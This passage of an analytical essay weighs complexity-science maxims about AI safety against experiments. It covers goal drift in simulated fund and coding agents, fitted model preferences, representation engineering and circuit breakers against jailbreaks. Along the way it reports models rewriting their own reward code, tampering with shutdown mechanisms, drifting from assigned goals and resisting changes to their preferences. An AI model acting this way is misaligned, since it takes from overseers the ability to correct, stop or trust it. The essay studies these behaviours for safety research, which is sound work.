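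Ammann also claims that the approach copes better with interactions between an agent and its environment. Suppose two chat models each flatter users in 5% of their conversations with paid testers. After release, one stays at 5% and the other rises to 20%, because its users reward flattery with high ratings and the developer trains on the ratings. Anyone who had compared the models only in the testers' environment would have judged them equally safe. To find the difference before release, a researcher has to test both models in both environments and compare the four results. The framing has some value because it gives researchers a reason to run such an experiment, but the method comes from statistics, where it has been used since the 1920s.

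Kulveit thinks complexity science remains distinctive partly for its taste in problems. Many mathematicians would find the internet distasteful to study, because it is just one graph and probably has no neat theorems. He suspects that without this distaste they could have found Barabási's ideas a decade earlier. Complexity scientists start with a system that matters and expect to find interesting mathematics in it. In Kulveit's view, AI safety research often lacks either this interest in real systems or physics' ambition to find deep theories that generalise. His own work has some of that ambition. Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, describes the work as an attempt to understand mathematically the complex systems that humans and AIs form together.

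Taste can guide research because it affects which problems people notice. It is harder to test than a formula, but some of the work it inspires is testable. One commenter under *On Complexity Science* was having language models play long-running games and analysing the output with techniques from finance and signal processing. The commenter also planned to put two models together and see which one moved further from its starting state towards the other's, and expected models with more memory to dominate. That prediction could be proved wrong, which makes it more useful than most of what people say about the field, but the commenter reported no results.

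However, if the case for complex-systems thinking rests on its methods, their successes do not specifically support that framing. A physicist who had never heard of complexity science could have used the same threshold formula.

### Whether to spread research out

A general lesson might improve the choice of research topics even if it provides no prediction or method. The clearest example is Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to diversify. They accept that an individual researcher may do best to specialise, but argue that the field as a whole should not put all its resources into the approach with the highest expected value, because it would have nothing left if that approach failed. They compare this diversification to an investor's portfolio.

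A commenter under their post argued that the analogy is mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance (how widely their returns might spread around the average), and they accept a lower expected return in exchange. People working on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they should maximise the expected reduction in risk and probably do not care about variance. The arithmetic supports this objection. If the only outcomes are catastrophe, with probability p, and no catastrophe, the variance is p(1 − p). It depends only on p, so safety researchers cannot trade one off against the other.

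Diversifying may still be right if it lowers p itself. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, and needs only one to succeed. Putting everyone on A gives a 40% chance of success. The table shows what could happen if 50 people work on each.

| Assumption | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, independent approaches | 30% | 20% | 44% |
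| Increasing returns, independent approaches | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Diminishing returns, but B succeeds only when A does | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The first row is the only one where splitting the researchers beats concentrating them. The numbers are invented, but they show that the advice depends on how much each extra researcher adds and on whether the approaches tend to fail together, both of which the finance analogy leaves out.

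The commenter expected increasing returns from the first few people in a field, since research is very hard to do alone, and diminishing returns later, though nobody knew where the change happens. If alignment research reduces risk only once it is fully mature, concentrating on the most likely path could be correct. People also have different strengths, and the commenter was much more productive in interpretability than in anything else they had tried. They still probably agreed with diversifying on balance, because trying several approaches helps show which ones deserve more effort.

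The objection does not apply to Hendrycks and Woodside's other argument, that the factors in safety multiply. If a good outcome requires both a technique that works and a company willing to use it, a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second give a 9% chance overall, while a 50% chance of each gives 25%. This is a reason to work on every necessary condition, but not to fund several rival techniques when one would be enough.

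*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines shared failure among safety techniques. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion, if the failures are independent and any one technique is enough to keep the system safe. If the ten always fail together, the risk stays at 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. Partial correlation also limits the benefit of combining techniques. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the total risk is at least 1%, even if the techniques are otherwise independent.

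Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. For example, companies may skip any technique that makes their systems perform much worse. Other weaknesses are specific to particular techniques. Training systems to debate each other in front of a human judge fails if falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths, and representation engineering, which changes patterns of activity inside a network, might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable pattern. They concluded that research should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of other techniques.

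This is a better rule than "diversify", because a funder can use it to choose between two proposals. It still depends on judgement, because Dung and Mai analysed the techniques theoretically and did not measure how often they fail together. Dung and Mai also point out that some techniques fit easily into the usual way of training language models and others assume a different training process, so a developer may be unable to combine all the techniques in a research portfolio. A technique that doesn't fit could still be useful in reserve.

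Funders act on this kind of reasoning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to fund alignment research worldwide. It later announced the programme's first 60 grants and a total of £27 million. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, said in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that outside researchers doing "uncorrelated work" become especially important if methods do not scale as it expects.

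That explanation doesn't require any view about complex systems. The same useful advice appeared in AI safety five years before Hendrycks and Woodside's post, in the Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017), which gave hedging and "unknown unknowns" as the reasons. It defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, on the grounds that no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. It also suggested that funders might filter proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery, which is more specific than anything in the maxim.

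### Predicting a pattern

Advice like this can be shown to be wrong, even though it doesn't predict exactly what will happen. In the best-known account of such claims, *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished between predicting a particular event and predicting a pattern, meaning a general kind of outcome whose details the theory leaves open. A pattern prediction is falsifiable because it rules some outcomes out. For example, biologists can't use Darwin's theory to forecast which species will exist in a million years, but if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

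Hayek was responding to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should prefer the theories that observations can most easily refute. Two observations can refute the theory that a planet moves in a circle around a known centre, because the first fixes the radius and the second can contradict it. Refuting the theory that the planet moves in an ellipse with a known centre and known axis directions takes at least three, because the first two only fix the shape. Popper would therefore test the circle first. Hayek thought that theories of complex phenomena need many variables, and that researchers who want to understand such phenomena have to accept some loss of testability.

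Hayek's essay *The theory of complex phenomena* distinguishes predicting a pattern from predicting particular values. An introduction to a reprint tests this distinction against chaos theory, which Edward Lorenz began to develop while the essay was in press. A simple example repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is a constant. When r is 4, a small error in x roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. But the pattern for a given r is easy to predict. For r between 1 and 3, x settles to a single value. Just above 3 it alternates between two values, from about 3.45 it cycles through four, and chaos begins at about 3.57.

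These are pattern predictions, but each includes a number that an experiment could contradict. The intervals between successive doublings also shrink by a ratio that approaches 4.67, and the same ratio holds for a wide class of other equations. Physicists have found roughly that ratio in heated fluids. The introduction's answer to Hayek is that researchers can often turn a prediction about a pattern into a more precise one about where that pattern changes into another, and then test it as strictly as Popper wanted.

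A general lesson can take many more runs to test than a numerical prediction. Suppose a company expects a larger model to break a certain rule more often than a smaller one, which breaks it in 1% of runs. If a theory predicts a rate of 10% for the larger model, about 100 runs of each model will usually reveal the difference. If the lesson is only that the rate will be higher, a rise to 2% would also confirm it, and detecting that rise takes about 2,300 runs of each. If the company found no difference after that many runs, it still could not be sure the lesson was wrong, because the rise might be even smaller.

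Vagueness also makes it hard to know which safety checks to run. A company that can run 20 of 200 possible checks, and knows only that something will go wrong, has a 10% chance of including the one check that would catch the problem. A theory that narrowed the candidates to 40 would raise the chance to 50%.

Relying on numbers can also mislead researchers. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek warned that in complex subjects researchers can measure only some of what matters. He thought economists had accepted a false theory, that unemployment results from too little total spending, because it was probably the only theory with strong quantitative evidence. Many economists would dispute the example, since spending does affect employment in a recession. But the warning applies to AI safety, where a company might rely on the behaviour its tests measure and neglect something more dangerous that they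 don't measure.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, separates two obstacles that his argument conflates. One is a shortage of data. The other is that the theory may be incomplete, so that even all the data would not yield a full explanation. Both obstacles are serious for a society adapting to AI. Data are much less of a problem inside a neural network, because researchers with access to the model can read every weight, record every unit's activity and rerun the same input as often as they like. A researcher who can offer only vague patterns about a network therefore has less excuse than Hayek's economists did.

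## Whether the general lessons make predictions that can fail

Experiments since 2022 bear on three of the general lessons: that systems develop goals of their own, that they resist correction, and that a large system behaves differently from the small one it grew from. Other work bears on Steinhardt's advice about training. An experiment supports a lesson only if the lesson predicted something about the size, conditions or direction of the effect beforehand, and a different result would have counted against the lesson.

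### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts) set the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so an agent could not pursue both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails containing arguments for the rival goal but no instruction to switch.

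To score drift, Arike and colleagues ran each agent with and without this pressure. If φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the share with pressure, then

drift = φ_b − φ_e if φ_e is smaller than φ_b, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. This is a proper measurement, but it counts falls below the baseline and ignores rises above it, so random variation alone produces a score above zero. If the difference between paired runs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04, which is too small to explain the main results.

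The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also stated that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal.

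In a harder version, an agent whose real goal was low emissions first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch. After 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), Sonnet still switched almost perfectly. Its drift score for purchases stayed at zero in all 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the wrong new ones.

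Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, which suggests that the main cause was not agents losing track of instructions far back in the text. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

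*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters. The prompt was even more explicit than the strong prompt in the original experiment, which probably helped.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. With extended reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. In that test, only Qwen3-235B drifted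 notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

If agents had a goal of their own, they should tend to drift towards it. In the fund simulation, they drifted towards or away from profit, depending on which way the messages pushed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent direction. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke the efficiency rule to protect security, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely broke a security rule to improve efficiency. It also gave up usefulness for privacy far more readily than privacy for usefulness, as did Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok Code Fast 1 instead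 drifted away from privacy.

The most likely explanation is that developers train most models to value security and privacy. This would also explain why Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. The explanation predicts which way a model will drift, based on what its developer rewarded in training, whereas Gall's maxim would have fitted drift towards or away from security equally well.

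The maxim also didn't specify how much drift to expect or under what conditions. Thirty quarters without drift do not refute it, because a supporter can always say that the drift would have come later. Steinhardt was a little more specific when he warned about feedback loops that cause rapid shifts in goals. An agent that copies its own past behaviour is in such a loop, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next. The test with filler text could have refuted this idea by showing that filler caused as much drift as a record of the agent's own actions. But Steinhardt did not say which loop to look for, and only the experiments suggested one. The result gives a company that hands work from one agent to another a reason to check the record that the second agent inherits.

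Drift is harder to score outside a simulation with two opposed goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. For example, a military planning agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be responding as intended or may have misinterpreted its orders.

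### Preferences that nobody assigned

A more direct test of the maxim is to look for preferences that no prompt gave the model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. The group included Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2022 list of maxims. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, switching the order of the options.

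From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. They treated the utility of outcome x as a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If μ(x) is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, it chooses x about 84% of the time. A model with consistent preferences will make choices that these numbers predict well, including choices left out of the fitting.

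The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

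Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran a stricter version in which 20 models had to begin the task they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, which creates cycles without any real preference. Excluding those models left a correlation of −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, which could be chance. The trend therefore seems real for questions, but for professional work it may come mainly from weak models choosing by position.

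Other researchers doubt that such choices reveal anything stable. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of countries again, using a four-point scale that forced a preference and a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. The forced choices were not necessarily random and may reflect a consistent bias that appears only when a model has to break a tie. Such a bias would be much less alarming than a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

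A single ranking may also fail to capture a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. If it has a single ranking with random noise, it must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than noise could explain. For example, when choosing whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

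Chawla and colleagues, two of whom work only at the Vermont Complex Systems Institute, explain this by analogy with voting. Voters who each have a consistent ranking can together produce a cycle, and a model may similarly switch between several consistent rankings. They estimated that models use between one and nearly five rankings, depending on the model and the task. For Gemma 4 31B, the estimate was one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. These results are compatible with the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a single ranking can predict a model's more frequent choice in most pairs and still get the frequencies wrong.

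Preferences also depend on the character a model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks for a model's usual assistant persona and six others, including a slacker and an evil character. The correlations between these utilities were mostly weak, and none was stronger than 0.51. If the model has goals of its own, many seem to belong to the persona rather than to the network as a whole.

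A goal should also affect what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and used them to predict about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of other models compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without seeing what had been promised. Zhou and Ackerman also tried several other changes to the prompt.

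| First prompt compared with second prompt | How often the panel preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome compared with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for good work compared with no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the panel could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. But their experiment measured only writing quality, and a preference might still affect which task an agent picks, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

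The maxim implied that large models would have preferences of some kind. This was a weak test, which it passed: random choices between outcomes would have counted against it, and the models didn't choose at random. It didn't predict what the preferences would be, or that they would become more consistent as models became more capable. The results are mixed for Steinhardt's two candidates, self-preservation and growth. Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AIs power without coercion, and that this didn't change with scale. Larger models more strongly disliked outcomes in which AIs gained power by coercion.

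Wang and colleagues found several preferences that no maxim covers. Models chose the shorter version of a job more readily when the job was sorting words or converting temperatures than when it was inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would upset the person asking, and preferred questions that led to the sort of abstract reflection they wrote when they could write anything. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because the goals of training do not easily explain them. But they couldn't test the models before the final stages of training, so they couldn't tell where the preferences came from.

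### Correction and shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to study corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They took pairs of outcomes where the model preferred one, described a future in which that preference had reversed, and asked how the model ranked this future. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. But the models were only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show current models actively resisting intervention.

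Menon and colleagues came closer to testing correction in practice. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, but the standard version of Claude and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch. Those two may have resisted the new goal, or they may not have noticed it, because Menon and colleagues edited the original prompt without sending a message to announce the change. If they switched as soon as they were told about the new goal in a message, the problem would be inattention, and a developer could fix it by announcing changes clearly.

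In experiments cited by *ShutdownMod* (2026), some models also tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The paper proposes testing this more widely by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and observing how the model responds. Testers can use existing benchmarks or recorded sessions with real developers, so they do not have to invent a scenario for each test. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and realistic recordings may help with this problem too.

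Evidence that models interfere with shutdown is important for safety whatever the cause, but it only weakly supports Steinhardt's maxim that systems tend to preserve themselves. Bostrom's argument about planning agents already implies that an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to keep running. Steinhardt's maxim also implies that some resistance should remain once the task is done. Testers could separate the two by sending the same shutdown request before and after the agent finishes. If resistance disappeared after completion, that would count against a general drive for self-preservation but not against Bostrom's argument. Steinhardt also forecast that resistance would become more common, but not by how much.

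### Larger systems that behave differently

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which seemed to confirm the maxim about size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when all L digits are right, the expected score is p to the power L. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected score on a ten-digit answer rises from 0.1% to 35%, but it stays close to zero for most of that time.

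The often-cited results on three-digit addition look different under the same calculation. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the three models' scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to an accuracy per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The apparent leap from 8% to 80% also spans a more than 13-fold increase in model size, and nobody had tested a model in between. Among these three models, accuracy per digit rose more with each doubling in size between the two smaller ones than between the two larger ones.

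Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 90% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two harsh scoring rules. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable metric. These results are strong evidence that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect an abrupt change in the network.

The jumps can still be harmful. An agent that must complete 50 steps without a mistake succeeds 8% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 61% of the time if each step works 99% of the time. A company that tracked only completed tasks would see a sudden new ability, which might be dangerous. If it also measured success on each step, it could see the change coming. The company could therefore use the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues to reduce the number of surprises, whereas the maxim is a warning to expect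 them. To forecast when the change will come, the company would also need a scaling law for success per step.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would look for a shorter description that still predicts behaviour, rather than a jump. By their standard, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted are a better candidate for emergence than addition is. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and about a thousand fitted numbers (an average and a variance for each outcome) predict the model's choices across them. But the description applies narrowly, since it changes with the persona and does not predict how well the model works for a reward.

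The maxim about size is almost impossible to refute, because nobody expected every behaviour to carry over unchanged to larger systems. Hendrycks and Woodside warned, more specifically, that an aligned small system may not stay aligned as it grows. The evidence for this is mixed. In the fund simulation, the newer and generally more capable models kept to their goals better. Larger models showed more aversion to coercive power, but also less acceptance of changes to their preferences.

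### Steinhardt's advice on training

Steinhardt's recommendations are easier to test than the maxims because they tell developers what to do. One is to start with high-quality oversight. He argued that if a model first trains under evaluators who are easy to fool, and developers improve them gradually, the model can learn to deceive them and then get better at deception as the evaluators improve.

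Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) tested part of this reasoning in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery of a user's political views. Then they put it in a setting where it could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Small rewards for bad behaviour can therefore lead to worse behaviour, as Steinhardt predicted, although he gave no rate. Equal rates of tampering in the two models would have counted against his prediction. But the experiment did not compare strong oversight from the start with oversight that improves gradually, which is the choice a developer faces.

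Steinhardt also recommended building safety in during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He doubted that fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) could repair a misaligned model. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had already tried using human preferences in pretraining, and he cited their work as a first step. Cameron Tice and colleagues later tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

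This is the best evidence for Steinhardt's advice, and he correctly predicted the direction of the effect. If later training had erased the difference, the result would have counted against him. But he based his advice on Gall's maxim that a large working system evolves from a small working one, and the experiment suggests a simpler explanation: models imitate what they read about AI. Developers can also use that explanation to decide what to change in the training text. Later training did weaken the effects, so pretraining matters, but it is not the only stage at which developers can improve a model.

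His advice to use diverse models rests on the hope that if one model acquires an unwanted goal, others that don't share it will act to stop it. Buying models from several companies may not provide much diversity. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more similar as capability rises, and they think this is probably because the models learn from overlapping data. Wang and colleagues compared models from ten providers and found a typical correlation of 0.79 between the models' preferences for types of question, and around 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks.

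Using a model from a different developer did not guarantee protection against drift in the fund simulation either. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini both continued the drift they inherited from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected it. However, these models were continuing another agent's work, and a model given the separate job of checking that work might have done better. Steinhardt added that diverse goals among AI systems could produce worse goals for the whole group. With that qualification, his advice does not predict whether a more varied set of models will be safer, so neither outcome could count against it.

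Finally, Steinhardt suggested training models on a variety of goals that they must stop pursuing after a certain point, in the hope that they would learn to have limited aims in general. The goal-switching experiments test whether a model can stop, because the agent has to give up a temporary goal at a stated point. Menon and colleagues told their agents to keep emissions low until the simulation passed a certain threshold, then to maximise profit. Most newer models recognised when the threshold had been passed. But when they took over after a long run by GPT-4o mini, most put new money into the right stocks while keeping the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten quarters. None of these experiments trained a model to stop, so they do not test whether the habit would spread to other tasks. A developer could test this by training one copy of a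 model to stop at a stated point in many kinds of task, then comparing it with a copy without this training on a kind that neither had seen. If the trained copy stopped no more often than the other, Steinhardt's hope would be wrong for that model.

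## Representation engineering compared with circuit analysis

The maxims are about what AI systems do, but Hendrycks has also used complexity to argue about how researchers should study the inside of a network. This argument is easier to test because it recommends one family of methods over another, and researchers have compared the two on the same tasks. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) builds on the earlier argument that reductionism is not enough for neural networks. It argues that researchers should start from representations, which are patterns of activity across many units that stand for concepts, rather than from neurons or circuits.

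They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, and would scale down mechanistic interpretability, the main branch of biology-style research. They would let some of that work continue, but they advise the field to plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not succeed.

### Whether a short explanation must fail

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main theoretical argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If such a paragraph could account for everything the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The explanation will leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

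Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument works against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph. But an auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and that can have a short answer even for a very large model. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, yet a few sentences about long multiplication explain them all. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that the table wastes space, but networks seem to waste space too. They note that models often keep much the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that individual parts explain little, but it is equally a sign that the model is larger than its behaviour requires.

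The argument also counts against representation engineering. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, take up about 16 gigabytes. A direction representing honesty in one of its layers is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. That is a compression of about two million to one, and it will lose edge cases too. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust any short account of a large network, whether it describes circuits, directions or something else.

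The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* reached a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems can't be predicted any faster than by letting them run. It argued that advanced AI would probably be such a system, as ecosystems often are, and that studying its internals in detail was therefore unlikely to yield reliable predictions. A commenter replied that fine detail can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knew how it searches and which positions it values could predict that it will win. Likewise, an auditor might find a computation that checks whether the model is in a test, change its result, and see the behaviour change. This would be what Hayek called a pattern prediction, made by starting from the parts.

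Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five disappointments. In one, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a second dataset, where it responded to different ones. Both are real failures, but the list also includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to matter most and do not describe circuits. The 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering, which Hendrycks co-wrote, treats saliency maps as a separate approach.

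### Finding a direction and using it

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) takes its contrast between the two approaches from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought by the connections between neurons and others by patterns across populations of neurons. The paper also cites the physicists Philip Anderson and Murray Gell-Mann on the need to study complex phenomena at their own level.

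To find a representation of honesty, a researcher writes pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request and answer, but one tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations (the numbers that the units output) in a chosen layer. Subtracting one set from the other should remove most of what the prompts have in common and leave the effect of the instruction. Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

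The researcher then reverses the sign of every second difference and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Without the reversals, the differences would all point roughly the same way, and subtracting their average, the first step of the analysis, would remove the direction the researcher is looking for. Zou and colleagues call the whole procedure linear artificial tomography, or LAT.

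A layer with only two units is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two pairs of prompts produce these activations:

| | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (6, 5) | (1, 2) | (5, 3) |
| Second pair | (4, 6) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |

Reversing the second difference gives (−3, −3). The line from there to (5, 3) goes 8 across and 6 up. Scaled to a length of 1, its direction is

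v = (0.8, 0.6)

To read the direction, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in v and adds the results. The honest prompts score 7.8 and 6.8, and the dishonest ones score 2.0 and 2.6. A new answer with activations (2, 4) scores 4.0, which is closer to the dishonest examples. The researcher needs a few labelled examples to tell which end of the line is honest, because the analysis does not determine this.

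The same direction can serve as a control. Adding 3v to (2, 4) gives (4.4, 5.8), which scores 7.0, about the same as an honest answer. Subtracting v pushes the other way. A third option is to remove the direction altogether. If R is the list of activations and R·v its score, then

R − (R·v)v = (2, 4) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 1.6)

which scores zero.

The example also shows how steering can go wrong. Suppose the second unit, on its own, represents how formal the answer is. Adding 3v raises it from 4 to 5.8, so the answer will be more formal as well as more honest. Real layers have thousands of units, but models seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so some overlap between concepts is hard to avoid.

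Zou and colleagues tested the reading step on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three Llama 2 models chose the answer they gave the highest probability, they were right 32% of the time on average. When the researchers asked the models how true each answer was, accuracy rose to 47%. Reading a truthfulness direction with LAT raised it to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The models therefore contained information about the right answer that their usual choices did not reflect, although asking them directly produced about half of the improvement.

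Accurately reading a concept from a model's activations establishes only a correlation. The model might represent honesty in a direction that has little influence on what it writes, and Zou and colleagues warned that a direction that works for reading may not work for control. They recommended stimulating the direction, removing it and then restoring it, as neuroscientists and geneticists do in their experiments. Biology-style researchers apply the same standard of evidence to circuits, although their unit of analysis is different.

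### Training with circuit breakers

The best-known safety application came a year later. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) sought to protect models against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce harmful text if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the internal states that produce such text. They named their method "circuit breakers" after the electrical device, and it does not require anyone to identify a circuit within the model.

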